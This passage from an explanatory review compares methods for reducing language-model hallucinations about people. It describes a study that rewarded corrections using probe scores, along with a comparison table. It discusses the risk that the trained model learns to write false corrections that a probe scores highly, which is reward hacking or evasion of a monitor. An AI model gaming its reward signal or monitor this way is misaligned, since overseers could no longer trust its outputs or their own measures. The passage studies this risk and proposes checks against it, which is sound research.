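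To prevent that last outcome, Prasad and colleagues computed the training rewards from a frozen copy of the original model. The model in training wrote a response, the frozen copy read it, and the probe scored the copy's activity. The trained model therefore couldn't earn a higher reward by altering its own internals, but it could still learn to write false corrections in a style that the probe tends to score highly.

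The results are somewhat reassuring. Gemini judged more of the responses successful as training went on, so the rising rewards weren't only a product of the probe's mistakes. The scoring probes also worked about as well on the trained model's activity as on the original's. But Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades. If it tends to accept a certain kind of plausible but false correction, the probe could learn to accept it too, and the evaluation would count those corrections as improvements. The researchers audited some labels by hand. They also acknowledge that longer training might make evasion easier than accuracy.

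A stronger check would be for people to verify corrections against sources Gemini didn't consult, at several points in a much longer training run. If the probe's scores kept rising while the verified success rate levelled off or fell, the model would be learning to satisfy the probe.

### Comparing the methods

The table includes the methods described in earlier sections. The gains aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different models and questions and calculated error rates differently.

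| Method | Signal | When it acts | Gain | Cost | Evidence on partly known people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing 200 features (Vicentino) | Features linked to known and unknown entities | During the answer | None; wrong answers rose from 62% to 77% | Correct answers fell from 8% to 0% | "Known" entities were mostly answered wrongly, but there is no separate group |
| Familiarity check (Brzezinka) | Familiarity of the name | Before the answer | Average errors fell from 84% to 70% in Bielik-11B | Refuses more often for less famous people | Misses most errors about the best-known people |
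| Refusal training (Cheang and colleagues) | Questions the model got wrong | During training | Refused 82% of questions behind unassociated errors | Refused 29.5% of questions it had answered correctly | Refused only 33% of questions behind associated errors |
| CASAL (Yang and colleagues) | Average difference between known and unknown questions | During training | False answers to unknown PopQA questions fell from 74% to 23% | Correct answers to known questions fell from about 75% to 68% | No separate result |
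| Extra reasoning (Calderon and colleagues) | None | Before the answer | Recovered 40 to 65% of stored facts that models couldn't recall directly | More computation, and false steps can cause new errors | Helped more with rare facts, but didn't test name recognition |
| Checking details (Obeso and colleagues) | Activity at each written detail | During the answer | Caught 72% of false details | Flagged 10% of true details | Included famous people, but no separate result |
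| Rewarding corrections (Prasad and colleagues) | Probe scores for details and corrections | During training and the answer | 58% fewer false details | Probes and up to 32 responses per flagged detail | No separate result |

Methods that check individual written details have the best chance of helping with partly known people, because they can respond differently to two claims about the same person. The famous athletes in Brzezinka's study would make a good first test, because small Bielik models often identified them correctly but added a false achievement. Researchers could train a detail probe on other people and run it on the models' answers about these athletes. The probe would need to flag an invented world championship but not the statement that Robert Lewandowski is a footballer.
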